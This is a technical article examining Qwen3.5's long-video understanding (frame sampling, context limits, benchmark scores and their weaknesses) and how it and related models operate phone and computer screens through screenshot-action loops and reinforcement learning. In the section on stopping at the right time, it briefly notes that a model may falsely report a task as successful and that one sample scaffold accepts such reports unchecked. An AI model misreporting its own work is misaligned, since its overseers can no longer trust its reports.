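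A video may need less stretching than its token count suggests. In MRoPE, a picture uses only as many position numbers as its longer side has tokens. The timestamps between pairs of frames make it likely that the software numbers each pair as a separate picture. If so, a pair of 21 by 11 tokens uses 21 positions, and its timestamp uses nine more. The whole 864,000-token film would then use about 108,000 positions, well within the native range. A factor of four might be more than it needs, and a smaller one would do less harm to short inputs. However the positions are numbered, the model would still have to handle over three times as many tokens as its native window holds.

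### What the hosted service accepts

The other way to get a million tokens is to pay for Qwen3.5-Plus, where no change of settings is necessary. For the April 2026 version, Alibaba Cloud lists a maximum input of 983,616 tokens in thinking mode. The service also limits each video:

- The file can be up to two hours long and 2 gigabytes in size, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Visual understanding models* (2026).
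- The service samples between 0.1 and 10 frames per second, two by default, and at most 8,000 frames in total, according to Alibaba Cloud's *DashScope API Reference*.
- The sampled frames can have at most 234,881,024 pixels in total, according to the same reference.

These are the limits as of late 2026, since the API reference also covers Qwen4, and the ones at launch may have been different.

The size limit allows only about 2.2 megabits per second for a two-hour film, so users will have to compress many high-definition films first. The compression probably does little harm, because the service shrinks the frames anyway.

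Because of the 8,000-frame cap, the default rate holds only for videos of up to 67 minutes. For a longer video, the service spreads the 8,000 frames evenly, so a two-hour film gets one frame every 0.9 seconds. Users of the OpenAI-compatible interface cannot change the cap.

The pixel limit is harder to interpret, because Alibaba doesn't state how it counts the two frames in a pair. If it counts both, the limit corresponds to 114,688 tokens. If it counts the pair once, the limit corresponds to 229,376 tokens. The second interpretation is probably right, because Qwen recommends exactly that number for the open model. A two-hour film would then get about 57 tokens per pair, with frames of roughly 320 by 180 pixels.

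On either reading, the frames of one film can fill less than a quarter of the million-token window. That leaves Qwen3.5-Plus room for the timestamps, a long conversation and a full answer, but a single video gets less detail than Qwen3-VL had in the needle test. Splitting the film may allow more detail, because a request can include up to 64 videos and the pixel limit appears to apply to each one separately. Four half-hour clips at two frames per second could have frames of about 480 by 256 pixels and would total about 930,000 tokens with their timestamps, which just fits. However, the timestamps would probably restart with each clip, so the user would have to explain the order of the clips and add the offsets.

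Alibaba also hosts the open model under its own name, but its documents give different context windows for it. Qwen lists 262,144 tokens for this service, while the April overview of visual models lists only 32k. With 32k, a two-hour film at one frame every ten seconds would have to be shown in frames about a third as wide and high as those in the table above.

"Up to two hours" is therefore a limit on the files the hosted service accepts. It doesn't guarantee a particular frame rate or sharpness. Hugging Face's code for the open model has no maximum duration, and a longer video gets fewer or smaller frames.

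### What the model never receives

The model doesn't see anything that happens entirely between two sampled frames. If frames are g seconds apart and an event is visible for d seconds, the chance that at least one frame captures it is d/g, or 1 if d is larger than g. A 0.2-second flash has a 40% chance of being captured at two frames per second, 22% on Qwen3.5-Plus with a two-hour film, and 2% with the released settings of the open model. Reasoning cannot recover a missing frame, although the model may guess what happened from the frames around it. Qwen's guide recommends a higher rate for fast action and a lower one for long or static videos, but these recommendations conflict for a long video with fast action, such as a two-hour football match.

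Small text is the next detail to be lost. When a film is reduced from 1,080 to 128 pixels in height, a subtitle 50 pixels tall shrinks to about 6, which is barely enough to form letters. The letters in a text message on a character's phone shrink from 20 pixels to about 2. At one frame every four seconds, those letters would be 6 or 7 pixels tall, but a message on screen for three seconds would have a one-in-four chance of not appearing in any frame.

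Small objects have the same problem. Qwen's example of a video question is how many porcelain jars were found in the niches of a tomb's main chamber. A jar 60 pixels wide in the original would be 7 pixels wide in a two-hour video at the default rate, less than a quarter of the width of one token. The model could probably tell that there are jars but would have difficulty counting them.

Short clips avoid most of this. By default, the hosted service allows up to 655,360 pixels per frame, or about 1,080 by 607. At two frames per second, a video can run for about six minutes at that resolution before it reaches the total limit. A user who needs a detail from a long film can ask the model to find the scene first, then send that scene as a separate clip. This works only if the first pass captured enough to identify the scene.

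Qwen3.5 does not process a video's sound, because only the separate Omni models accept audio. It can detect dialogue, music, narration and off-screen gunshots only if something visible reveals them. Without sound, a two-hour lecture with a few slides may contain very little of what the lecturer taught.

Users can supply the speech as text. A 10,000-word transcript would take about 13,000 tokens, which fits in the native window alongside the video at one frame per second, even with 32,768 tokens reserved for the answer. If the transcript has timestamps, the model can match speech to frames, but it still misses tone of voice and any sound the transcript leaves out.

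## How well Qwen3.5 understands long videos

Alibaba supports its claim about long videos with scores on six benchmarks. Only two of them, LVBench and MLVU, contain videos as long as two hours, and Alibaba published no separate scores for the longest videos in either. Its launch post and model card also don't report a two-hour needle-in-a-haystack test for Qwen3.5. Qwen3-VL scored 99.5% on such a test.

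### What the benchmarks test

| Benchmark | Videos | Average length | Questions | Answer format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LVBench | 103 | 68 minutes | 1,549 | 4 options |
| Video-MME | 900 | 17 minutes | 2,700 | 4 options |
| MLVU | 1,730 | 15 minutes | 3,102 | 4 or 6 options; some written answers |
| Video-MMMU | 300 | 8 minutes | 900 | mostly multiple choice, up to 10 options |
| MMVU | 1,529 | 51 seconds | 3,000 | 5 options or a short written answer |

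The sixth, MVBench, uses clips that average 16 seconds.

LVBench is the best match for Alibaba's claim. For *LVBench*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) collected YouTube videos of at least 30 minutes, including sports matches, documentaries and cartoons. The dataset's description page, THUDM's *LVBench* (2024), gives a maximum length of two hours. The model picks one of four answers to each question, such as why player number 4, in white, pushed down player number 17, in purple. The researchers removed the sound and chose videos in which all the important information is visible, so the test suits a model that does not process audio. People scored 94.4% on it.

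*MLVU* (Zhou, Shu and colleagues, 2024) uses videos from three minutes to more than two hours long. For one of its nine tasks, several short clips of an action are inserted into a long, unrelated video, and the model has to count how often the action occurs. In another, it has to put inserted clips in order, and in a third, it answers a question about a single inserted clip. These three tasks resemble a needle test. Alibaba reports only the average over the seven multiple-choice tasks, which leaves out the two in which the model summarizes the video or describes a scene. It doesn't specify whether it used the development questions, which have four options, or the test questions, which have six.

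The videos in *Video-MME* (Fu, Dai and colleagues, 2024) are at most an hour long. A third are under two minutes, a third last 4 to 15 minutes and a third last 30 to 60 minutes. In one of the long videos, a man is injured at 3:35 and reappears at 27:30, and the model has to identify what injured him. The questions are multiple choice, and software compares the model's answer with the correct letter.

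The other two tests depend more on expert knowledge than on video length. *Video-MMMU* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) has three questions for each of 300 college-level videos. The first is about a detail in the video, the second tests whether the model understood the material, and the third requires the model to apply it to a new problem. In one video, a lecturer works out a trajectory time for a launch angle of 25 degrees, and the model has to repeat the calculation for 30 degrees. A program extracts the letter or number from each answer and marks it.

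*MMVU* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses silent clips of at most 228 seconds from subjects such as chemistry and medicine. A model might have to recognise the stages of a reaction from a colour change or the formation of a solid. About 62% of the questions have five options, and the rest need a written answer, usually one or two words.

### Alibaba's scores

| Benchmark | Qwen3-VL | Qwen3.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Kimi K2.5 |
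|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LVBench | 63.6 | 75.5 | 76.2 | 73.7 | 75.9 |
| MLVU (multiple choice) | 83.8 | 86.7 | 83.0 | 85.6 | 85.0 |
| Video-MME with subtitles | 83.8 | 87.5 | 88.4 | 86.0 | 87.4 |
| Video-MME without subtitles | 79.0 | 83.7 | 87.7 | 85.8 | 83.2 |
| Video-MMMU | 80.0 | 84.7 | 87.6 | 85.9 | 86.6 |
| MMVU | 71.1 | 75.4 | 77.5 | 80.8 | 80.4 |
| MVBench | 75.2 | 77.6 | 74.1 | 78.1 | 73.5 |

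Compared with its rivals, Qwen3.5 does well on the two tests with the longest videos. It leads on MLVU and is roughly level with Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 on LVBench, where its gap to Gemini is about 11 of 1,549 questions. It does worst on MMVU, 5 points behind Kimi K2.5, even though every clip in that test is under four minutes. Qwen3.5 also trails Gemini and Kimi on factual questions about images, so a lack of knowledge probably explains more of the MMVU gap than difficulty with video does.

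The largest improvement over Qwen3-VL is 11.9 points, on LVBench. The improvement is only 7.8 points over the non-thinking version of Qwen3-VL, which scored 67.7.

Alibaba Cloud does not specify the frame rate, frame limit or resolution used for any of these scores. Such settings can affect a score by more than the gap between the leading models. Wang and colleagues measured Gemini 2.5 Pro at 67.4 on LVBench, while the Qwen3-VL team measured the same model at 73.0. This 5.6-point difference is more than twice the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 in the table.

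Alibaba also did not break the scores down by length. Every model that Fu and colleagues tested did worse on long videos than on short ones. Without subtitles, Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best at the time, scored 81.7% on short videos and 67.4% on long ones. If Qwen3.5's scores drop similarly, its Video-MME average of 83.7 implies about 76 on videos of 30 to 60 minutes, close to its LVBench score. This estimate is rough because newer models may lose less accuracy on longer videos.

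### How much speech contributes

Subtitles raise Qwen3.5's score on Video-MME from 83.7 to 87.5. It answers about 100 more of the 2,700 questions correctly, which cuts its mistakes by a little under a quarter.

The benefit of subtitles is probably larger for long videos. In this benchmark, a long video's subtitles average about 6,500 words, compared with 200 for a short one. Subtitles raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score by 10 points on long videos and 3 on short ones. The average also includes 156 videos without subtitles.

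Subtitles raised the scores of Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-VL by similar amounts (4.2 and 4.8 points), but those of Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 by less than one point. Gemini and GPT-5.2 may get more from the pictures alone. Gemini can also process sound, and Alibaba doesn't state whether it removed the soundtrack for the run without subtitles. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 3.8 points lower with subtitles, which is hard to explain unless something went wrong in one of the runs.

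### An independent test with more demanding questions

In *Video-MME-v2*, Fu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3.5 themselves on a new benchmark of 800 videos and 3,200 questions. Each question has eight options, so random guessing would score about 12.5%. At least one wrong option fits part of the evidence but contradicts a detail. Over 80% of the videos date from 2025 or later, so they are less likely to be in models' training data.

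The questions come in groups of four about the same video. One group is about a character who fakes their death. The model has to find the signs that the character died, notice details that don't fit, infer the purpose of the deception and then draw a conclusion. Besides ordinary accuracy, the researchers calculate a group score that gives less credit for isolated right answers.

All the AI models below except GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 are either labeled as thinking versions in the results or reason by default. People and Gemini 3 Pro received audio instead of subtitles.

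| Model | Frames per video | Accuracy with subtitles or sound | Accuracy with pictures only | Group score with subtitles or sound | Group score with pictures only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 94.9 | – | 90.7 | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 per second | 66.1 | 56.8 | 49.4 | 38.2 |
| Qwen3.5 | 512 | 55.9 | 48.8 | 39.1 | 30.3 |
| Qwen3.5 | 64 | 48.9 | 39.3 | 30.6 | 20.7 |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 55.6 | 44.7 | 37.0 | 26.4 |
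| Kimi K2.5 | 64 | 54.4 | 46.0 | 36.1 | 27.3 |
| Qwen3-VL | 512 | 47.2 | 36.8 | 28.1 | 19.0 |
| Qwen3-VL | 64 | 44.9 | 33.3 | 26.3 | 15.9 |

Qwen3.5 had the highest score of any open model in the test, but it needed 512 frames to pass Kimi K2.5 with 64 frames and GPT-5 with 50. With 64 frames, Qwen3.5 scored clearly below both.

Qwen3.5 compares more favourably with Qwen3-VL. Raising the number of frames from 64 to 512 improved Qwen3-VL's group score by 1.8 points and Qwen3.5's by 8.5, which is good independent evidence that Qwen3.5 makes better use of a longer video input. With 64 frames and thinking mode off, Qwen3.5 scored 24.5 and Qwen3-VL 25.0, so the newer model's advantage depends on more frames, thinking mode, or both.

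Extra frames help only some models in the series. With 512 frames, the 122-billion-parameter Qwen3.5's score fell from 26.7 to 25.1 and the 35-billion-parameter model's fell from 25.8 to 23.9, while the 27-billion and 9-billion models improved. The researchers don't explain the difference.

They also sort the questions into three levels. These are the large Qwen3.5's group scores with subtitles:

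| Level | Examples | 64 frames | 512 frames | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: gathering information | recognising objects, reading text, matching sound to pictures | 34.8 | 50.3 | 94.8 |
| 2: change over time | order of events, counting repeated actions, cause and effect | 30.4 | 41.8 | 91.1 |
| 3: complex reasoning | plot, social behaviour, physical possibility | 28.4 | 30.7 | 87.9 |

*Video-MME-v2* argues that models fail at complex reasoning partly because mistakes at the lower levels carry over. Qwen3.5's results give this only limited support. With eight times as many frames, Qwen3.5 improved by 15.5 points on level 1 and 11.4 on level 2, but only 2.3 on level 3. If missing visual information were the main obstacle to following a plot, level 3 would probably have improved more. However, the levels use different questions, so this is not a direct test.

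Level 2 is the closest thing here to a test of event order, because many of its questions are meant to be unanswerable if the frames are shuffled. Qwen3.5 scores 41.8 with subtitles, less than half the human score, and 36.5 without them.

These results don't directly test Alibaba's two-hour claim, because the videos average 10.4 minutes and 99% are under 20 minutes. Sampling 512 frames gives one every 1.2 seconds in a video of average length, but would give one every 14 seconds in a two-hour video.

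### Do multiple-choice scores overstate understanding?

A model can choose the right option without understanding the video, most simply by guessing. If Qwen3.5 knew the answers to a share k of the LVBench questions and guessed the rest, its score would be

k + (1 − k)/4.

Qwen3.5's score of 75.5% then gives a k of about 67%. The same correction lowers the human score only from 94.4% to 92.5%, so the gap between Qwen3.5 and people grows from 19 points to 25.

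General knowledge can also be enough to answer a question without the video. Fu and colleagues give the example of a question about the biggest achievement of Argentina's number 10 in 2022, which anyone who follows football could answer. They gave their questions to Gemini 1.5 Pro without the videos and had the question writers revise those it could answer.

Wang and colleagues removed questions that two language models both answered correctly from the text alone. They then tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Seed1.5-VL and Qwen2.5-VL with no frames, and all three scored close to chance. Accuracy rose as the models received more frames, with the largest jump between 50 frames and one frame per second. This is strong evidence that those three models need the video to answer LVBench's questions. The same may not be true of Qwen3.5, which is newer and may know more, and nobody outside Alibaba can check whether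 the videos were in its training data. Alibaba's launch documents don't include a score without the video, which would have helped settle this.

The objection is more serious for Video-MMMU. In science, engineering, medicine and business, Hu and colleagues took the third question for each video from the image benchmarks MMMU and MMMU-Pro, on which Qwen3.5 scores 85.0 and 79.0 without any lecture. They found that watching the lecture improved performance on this kind of question by 33.1% for people, 15.6% for GPT-4o and 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A high score on Video-MMMU therefore partly measures a model's prior knowledge.

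**Recognising an answer.** Even when a question requires the video, the model can use the answer options to work out what to look for. In the earlier example of a character who lies to her sister, a list of four possible motives would narrow the search through the film considerably. When a user asks for a summary, the model has no options to guide it.

The two written tasks in MLVU would test this better, but Alibaba left them out. GPT-4o, the best model when Zhou and colleagues published the benchmark, averaged 54.5% on the multiple-choice tasks and 4.94 out of 10 for its summaries. Another AI model has to mark the written answers, and it may make mistakes. Marking multiple-choice answers only requires comparing letters, which is exact, takes little compute and is something anyone can repeat.

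Not all multiple-choice questions are needle tests, either. Fu and colleagues measured how much footage a person needs to see to confirm the answer to each of a sample of Video-MME questions. For the long videos, which average about 40 minutes, the median was about 15 minutes.

*Video-MME-v2* argues that ordinary accuracy greatly overstates ability because models often answer one question correctly but fail related ones. For groups of questions that test a single skill, its score is the square of the share of correct answers, so three out of four scores 56% and two out of four scores 25%. For groups that follow a chain of reasoning, correct answers after the first mistake don't count.

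Squaring lowers any imperfect score, however, even if there is nothing unusual about the pattern of mistakes. If a model answers each question correctly with probability p, independently of the others, its expected score on the single-skill groups is

p² + p(1 − p)/4.

Given Qwen3.5's accuracy of 55.9%, the formula predicts a score of 37.4 on these groups, and the model scored 39.0. For people, the formula predicts 91.3, and they scored 91.7. The calculation is approximate because the accuracy figures cover both kinds of group. It suggests that right answers were scattered almost at random across related questions, both for Qwen3.5 and for people. This fits the team's view that Qwen3.5's skills are patchy, but since people's answers show the same pattern, the group score is mostly a stricter measure of accuracy.

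Without subtitles, Qwen3.5 gets 83.7% on Video-MME and 48.8% on Video-MME-v2. After the correction for guessing, these become 78% and 41%, so the larger number of options explains very little of the drop. Newer videos, more plausible wrong answers and harder questions probably all contribute, as do questions about sound, which Qwen3.5 cannot hear. The Video-MME-v2 team also revised its questions after trying them on leading models such as Gemini 3 Pro. Revising questions this way tends to make them hard for current models, so the gap between models and people may be wider on this benchmark than on questions ordinary users would ask.

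Multiple-choice scores are still useful for comparing models. Qwen3.5 scores well above Qwen3-VL in both Alibaba's table and the independent test, and Gemini 3 Pro scores above Qwen3.5 on general video questions in both. The scores are much less reliable as estimates of how often Qwen3.5 would correctly answer a user's own question about a film.

### Scores since February 2026

In Alibaba's February table, Gemini 3 Pro scored highest on LVBench, Video-MME and Video-MMMU, GPT-5.2 on MMVU and MVBench, and Qwen3.5 on MLVU. In April, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest group score on Video-MME-v2, at 49.4.

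*WeMM-Video* (2026), a November paper on a family of open video models, gives a more recent comparison. Gemini 3 Flash scores highest in its main table, with 86.4 on Video-MME and 86.9 on Video-MMMU. Alibaba's later Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which is less than a tenth the size of Qwen3.5, scores 82.5 and 83.7. These scores are about a point below Qwen3.5's February scores of 83.7 (without subtitles) and 84.7, although the test settings may differ. Several companies have released stronger models since February, so the records in December 2026 are probably higher than any of these figures.

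## How Qwen3.5 operates phone and computer screens

Qwen3.5 operates a screen by exchanging actions and screenshots with its scaffold. Each turn of this loop has four steps:

1. The scaffold takes a screenshot and sends it to the model with the user's goal, a list of allowed actions and a record of the task so far.
2. The model reasons about the screen and names an action, such as a click at a certain point.
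3. The scaffold turns this into a real mouse, keyboard or touch event.
4. The scaffold waits for the screen to change, then takes the next screenshot.

The loop ends when the model declares the task finished or the scaffold reaches its step limit.

Qwen3.5's launch post and model card include neither a scaffold for operating screens nor a list of screen actions. Alibaba published both for GUI-Plus, a hosted model it sells for operating screens. Qwen's *GUI-Plus 界面交互*, a guide in Chinese, includes a complete sample program, and Alibaba Cloud's *GUI-Plus* is the English version. The newest GUI-Plus model dates from 26 February 2026, ten days after Qwen3.5, but Alibaba does not say how the two are related.

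The other close relative is Qwen-CUA, a computer-use model that the Qwen team and the research group XLang Lab published in August 2026. Its model card, Xlang Lab's *Qwen-CUA*, lists the same architecture as Qwen3.5, including the number of layers and experts. The accompanying paper, *Qwen-CUA* (Lu, Bai and colleagues, 2026), describes the training in detail but does not name the partly trained model that the team started from, so Qwen-CUA may or may not share Qwen3.5's pretraining.

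### A spreadsheet task, step by step

Suppose a user has a spreadsheet open on a screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels and asks the model to add up the amounts in column B and save the file. With GUI-Plus's desktop actions, the task might go like this:

| Turn | What the screenshot shows | Action the model writes | What the scaffold does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | amounts in B2 to B13, B14 empty | left_click at (125, 500) | clicks 240 pixels from the left and 540 from the top |
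| 2 | B14 selected | type "=SUM(B2:B13)" | pastes the formula |
| 3 | the formula in B14 | key: Enter | presses Enter |
| 4 | a total in B14 | key: Ctrl and S | presses both keys |
| 5 | a window asking which file format to keep | left_click at (560, 560) | clicks at pixel (1075, 604) |
| 6 | the window gone, the total still there | terminate, with status "success" | stops the loop |

The user did not specify a file format. A fixed script written for this task would probably have stopped at turn 5, but the model can read the question and choose an answer. The task took six runs of a 397-billion-parameter model and would take a person a few seconds. Qwen-CUA also writes one action per turn, while the interfaces for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 can combine several actions in one turn.

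### From coordinates to pixels

The coordinates in this example run from 0 to 1,000, as they did in Qwen2-VL and Qwen3-VL. The scaffold converts the click at (125, 500) to pixels by calculating 0.125 × 1,920 = 240 and 0.5 × 1,080 = 540.

Qwen3.5 almost certainly uses this scale, although Alibaba's documents do not confirm it directly. Qwen's guide to its hosted vision models lists coordinates from 0 to 999 for Qwen3-VL and in pixels for Qwen2.5-VL, but has no entry for Qwen3.5. The February version of GUI-Plus works on a screen of "1000x1000", and Qwen-CUA uses 0 to 999. If the scaffold divides by 999 instead of 1,000, the result changes by less than 2 pixels on a screen 1,920 pixels wide.

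One of Alibaba's own examples seems to contradict this. Both GUI-Plus guides show a reply that clicks at (2530, 314), which is impossible on a scale that ends at 1,000. The reply is probably left over from an older model that worked in pixels. The usage record in the Chinese guide lists the older GUI-Plus as the model and 6,743 visual tokens for the 3,008-by-1,758-pixel screenshot. That is exactly the count produced by the 28-by-28-pixel tokens that Qwen2.5-VL used (107 × 63, plus two markers). The sample program would convert the reply to a click 7,610 pixels from the left, far off the screen.

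### The published actions

| Purpose | Desktop | Phone |
|---|---|---|
| pointing | left_click (also right, middle, double and triple), mouse_move, left_click_drag | click, long_press, swipe |
| scrolling | scroll, hscroll (sideways) | swipe |
| keys and text | key, type | key, type, system_button (Back, Home, Menu or Enter) |
| opening an app | click its icon | open |
| managing the task | wait, answer, interact, terminate | wait, answer, interact, terminate |

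The model uses "interact" to ask the user for help with a window that blocks progress. Qwen-CUA has a similar list of actions, but it can also hold down a key or mouse button and request a new screenshot.

The prompt supplies these lists, so developers can give Qwen3.5 other actions or other names, but their choice may affect how well it works. The Qwen team warns that GUI-Plus gives different results if developers depart from the recommended prompt, and that its old and new versions need different prompts. Nobody outside Alibaba knows which prompt matches Qwen3.5's training.

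### What screenshots cost

Qwen's formula for images on the hosted service rounds each side to a multiple of 32 pixels and adds two markers to the visual tokens. A screenshot of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels becomes 60 × 34 = 2,040 visual tokens, or 2,042 with the markers. A phone screen of 1,080 by 2,400 pixels becomes 2,552 with the markers.

Fifty desktop screenshots therefore take up about 102,000 tokens. The total bill grows faster than the number of screenshots because the scaffold resends the history at every turn. If it keeps every screenshot, it sends the first one 50 times in a 50-turn task. The table compares keeping every screenshot with the memory schemes of Qwen-CUA and GUI-Plus. It counts only screenshots and uses Qwen's Beijing list price for Qwen3.5, 1.2 yuan per million input tokens for requests of up to 128,000 tokens.

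| Screenshots kept | Visual tokens at turn 50 | Total over 50 turns | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 102,100 | 2.60 million | 3.1 yuan |
| up to 20 (Qwen-CUA) | 40,840 | 1.38 million | 1.7 yuan |
| the current one and four earlier ones (GUI-Plus) | 10,210 | 0.49 million | 0.6 yuan |

The model's output costs much less. Qwen-CUA averages about 250 output tokens per turn on one desktop benchmark. Fifty turns of that length would cost 0.09 yuan at Qwen3.5's output price, though Qwen3.5 may reason at greater length.

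On long tasks, an agent using the open model's native context window cannot keep every screenshot. Alibaba's hosted version of the open model accepts 258,048 input tokens in thinking mode, enough for 126 desktop screenshots if there is no text. Qwen-CUA took an average of 219 turns on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of long office and everyday tasks. Qwen3.5-Plus could fit 219 screenshots in its million-token window, but keeping them all would raise the cost of every turn.

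When a 21st screenshot arrives, Qwen-CUA's scaffold replaces the oldest ten with a short placeholder but keeps the model's reasoning and actions from those turns. The beginning of the input then stays the same for ten turns, so the server can reuse the keys and values it already calculated. Dropping one screenshot per turn would change the input near the beginning every time, and the server would have to recalculate most of it. Qwen3.5-Plus offers this reuse if the developer requests it. Alibaba's hosted version of the open model does not, so users there can save only by sending less input.

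### The skills involved

Grounding, or finding the right point on the screen, is the most visible skill. A checkbox 16 pixels wide covers a quarter of one visual token, and the model must click within 8 pixels of its centre. High-resolution screens make this harder. By default, the hosted service shrinks a screenshot of 3,840 by 2,160 pixels to about 2,144 by 1,184, so a 20-pixel icon becomes 11 pixels wide. A high-resolution setting avoids the shrinking but uses about 8,200 tokens instead of 2,500.

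Operating a screen takes planning as well as accurate clicking. In the Chinese guide's phone example, the user wants today's price for the Sheraton hotel in Jinan from the travel app Ctrip. The model opens the app, waits for an advertisement to finish, closes an update notice and taps the search bar. The location is set to Xiamen, so the model taps that field and types "Jinan". The user did not spell out these steps, and skipping the change of city could have led to the wrong hotel.

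Suppose the user had asked for the cheapest of six hotels. GUI-Plus's sample program keeps the last four turns in full, but keeps only a short description of the action from each older turn, such as "tap the second hotel". A price the model saw eight turns ago is lost unless the model included it in that description. Qwen-CUA's scaffold makes the price easier to recall because it keeps the model's reasoning, where the model is more likely to have noted it.

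The model must also detect when an action has failed, and the record of earlier steps can mislead it. GUI-Plus's prompt lists 15 desktop actions, but the main loop of the sample program handles only 11. If the model outputs a drag action to move a slider, the program prints that it doesn't recognise the action but still adds it to the history. The history then includes a drag that never happened, so the model has to rely on the next screenshot to tell that the slider hasn't moved.

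Finally, the model has to stop at the right time. At turn 4 of the spreadsheet task, a model might wrongly treat the file as saved after pressing Ctrl and S, and finish without answering the format question. Some tasks are impossible, and the right response is to report failure. OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the OSWorld desktop benchmark, has 32 such tasks out of 360. Xlang Lab warns that a model's report of success does not prove that the task succeeded, and recommends checking the final state separately. GUI-Plus's sample program has no such check. It accepts whatever status the model reports, and stops after 30 turns if the model has not reported one.

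### Pixels, accessibility trees and programming interfaces

A scaffold can also operate software without screenshots. Many applications provide an accessibility tree, a structured list of the buttons, fields and text on screen, mainly so that screen readers can describe them to blind users. Web pages have a similar structure called the DOM. Some programs also have a programming interface (API), which lets other software send them commands directly.

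For the spreadsheet, a good accessibility tree would list cell B14 with its exact position and contents, so the model wouldn't have to find it in a picture. With a programming interface or a command line, the model could write a few lines of code to add up the column and save the file, which would take one or two turns instead of six.

A model that works from screenshots can be used with almost any application, because it receives the same image the user sees and needs no special support from the software. Accessibility trees are often incomplete, and they are little help with a drawing or a remote desktop that arrives as a video stream. Many programs have no programming interface, or one that covers only some functions.

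Lu and colleagues tested a combination on MyPCBench, a set of 184 tasks on a simulated user's personal computer. They ran two models with mouse and keyboard only, then added Bash, a command-line tool:

| Model | Turns without Bash | Turns with Bash | Score without Bash | Score with Bash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7 | 69.3 | 53.4 | 51.6 | 41.8 |
| Qwen-CUA | 63.6 | 49.1 | 58.7 | 55.1 |

Access to Bash shortened the tasks by about 23% for both models but lowered both scores. The team says the scores fell because the models have not learned when to switch between Bash and screen control. That is plausible for Qwen-CUA, which was trained without a command line, and the team expects training on both to recover the loss. The team sees screen control as a fallback for an agent that uses code or other tools wherever it can. Alibaba had already moved in this direction in July with the model in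 *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026), which combines screen actions and commands in one action list.

### Reinforcement learning for agents

Alibaba describes only in general terms how it trained Qwen3.5 to act as an agent. According to Qwen, reinforcement learning covered "million-agent environments" with increasingly complex tasks. An environment is a setting where the model can act and get a score, such as a simulated shop or a virtual desktop. "Million-agent environments" could mean a million environments or a million agents running in fewer of them. Alibaba Cloud says the team did not target particular benchmarks.

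Agent tasks are awkward to train on because some attempts take much longer than others. Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at a task, and 15 finish in five minutes but one takes 40. If the system has to wait for all 16 before it updates the model, most of the GPUs sit idle for 35 minutes. Alibaba therefore used an asynchronous system, in which some GPUs run new attempts while others train the model on finished ones. Alibaba Cloud reports that this and other changes made training three to five times as fast, but does not specify what system it compared against.

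The drawback is that the model can change during an attempt, so some of the training data comes from an outdated version. Alibaba says it limits this staleness but does not say by how much.

Alibaba has disclosed almost nothing about screen tasks in particular. It hasn't said how many there were, which applications they used, how it scored attempts, or whether people supplied examples. Its only graph of how agent skills improved with more environments shows the model's average rank on five planning and tool-calling benchmarks, none of which tests controlling a screen through screenshots. Alibaba also published scores on three screen benchmarks, but not the prompt, the step limit or the number of screenshots kept. It may also have trained Qwen3.5 on some of the GUI data made for Qwen3-VL.

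The later model, Qwen-CUA, is the best available guide to how training a model to operate screens works. Lu and colleagues built about 40,000 tasks, each with an instruction, a starting state for the computer and a program that inspects the final state and gives a reward between 0 and 1. They drew on *CUA-Gym* (2026), which describes coding agents that write all three parts together. Because the program checks the final state, any route to the right result counts. This check also avoids the errors of an AI judge, which make training unstable according to *CUA-Gym*.

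For each task, the system collects 16 attempts and compares each reward r with the group's average r̄ and standard deviation σ:

advantage = (r − r̄) / σ.

If 4 of the 16 attempts succeed, r̄ is 0.25 and σ is 0.43. Each success gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58, so training makes the actions in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. If all 16 succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. Before each round of reinforcement learning, the team therefore ran the model on every task eight times and kept the tasks it solved at least once but not every time. As the model improves, this selection shifts towards harder tasks, which may be what Alibaba means by rising complexity in Qwen3.5's training.

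To deal with outdated attempts, the system calculates a ratio ρ for each token, which is its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the version that wrote it. It then multiplies the usual update by

w = 4p(1 − p), where p = 1/(1 + e^(−τ(ρ − 1))).

The constant τ is 1 for successful attempts and slightly higher for unsuccessful ones. If the model hasn't changed, ρ is 1 and the token gets its full weight, so w is 1. With τ at 1, w falls to 0.79 when the token has become twice as likely and to 0.18 when it has become four times as likely.

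Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, which is a crude way to assign credit. If the model clicks the wrong menu, recovers and completes the task, training reinforces the wrong click along with the recovery. This should average out if wrong clicks are more common in failed attempts.

The final run used 512 GPUs for about five days, half to run the model and half to update it, with up to 2,000 virtual computers active at once. The score on held-out tasks rose from 0.734 to 0.770. Such a small gain for so much computing suggests that much of the model's skill came from earlier stages, which included demonstrations by people and by other models. Qwen-CUA scores far higher than Qwen3.5 on OSWorld-Verified, so any screen training Qwen3.5 had was probably smaller or less effective.

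### Demonstrations

Alibaba and NVIDIA both say Qwen3.5 can operate user interfaces, but the copy of the launch post on Alibaba Cloud's site has no worked example. The model card has an example in which the user writes "Help me organize my desktop", but it demonstrates tool calling and involves no screenshots. The program gives Qwen3.5 a tool for reading and moving the files in the desktop folder.

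Alibaba's detailed screen demonstrations use the related models. One is the hotel search on Ctrip, but the published record ends after the model types the city, before any price appears. The desktop program for GUI-Plus comes with the task of opening Chrome and searching for Alibaba on Baidu, a Chinese search engine. For Qwen-CUA, the team built an internal Chrome extension and showed the model buying and configuring a virtual machine from a cloud provider, with a request for the user's approval before important steps. The developers chose these examples and did not publish how many attempts each one took.

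## How well Qwen3.5 completes tasks on screens

Alibaba supports its claim about phones and computers with scores on three benchmarks. ScreenSpot-Pro tests whether a model can find one element in a screenshot. OSWorld-Verified tests whole tasks on a working computer, and AndroidWorld tests them on a simulated phone.

### What the benchmarks test

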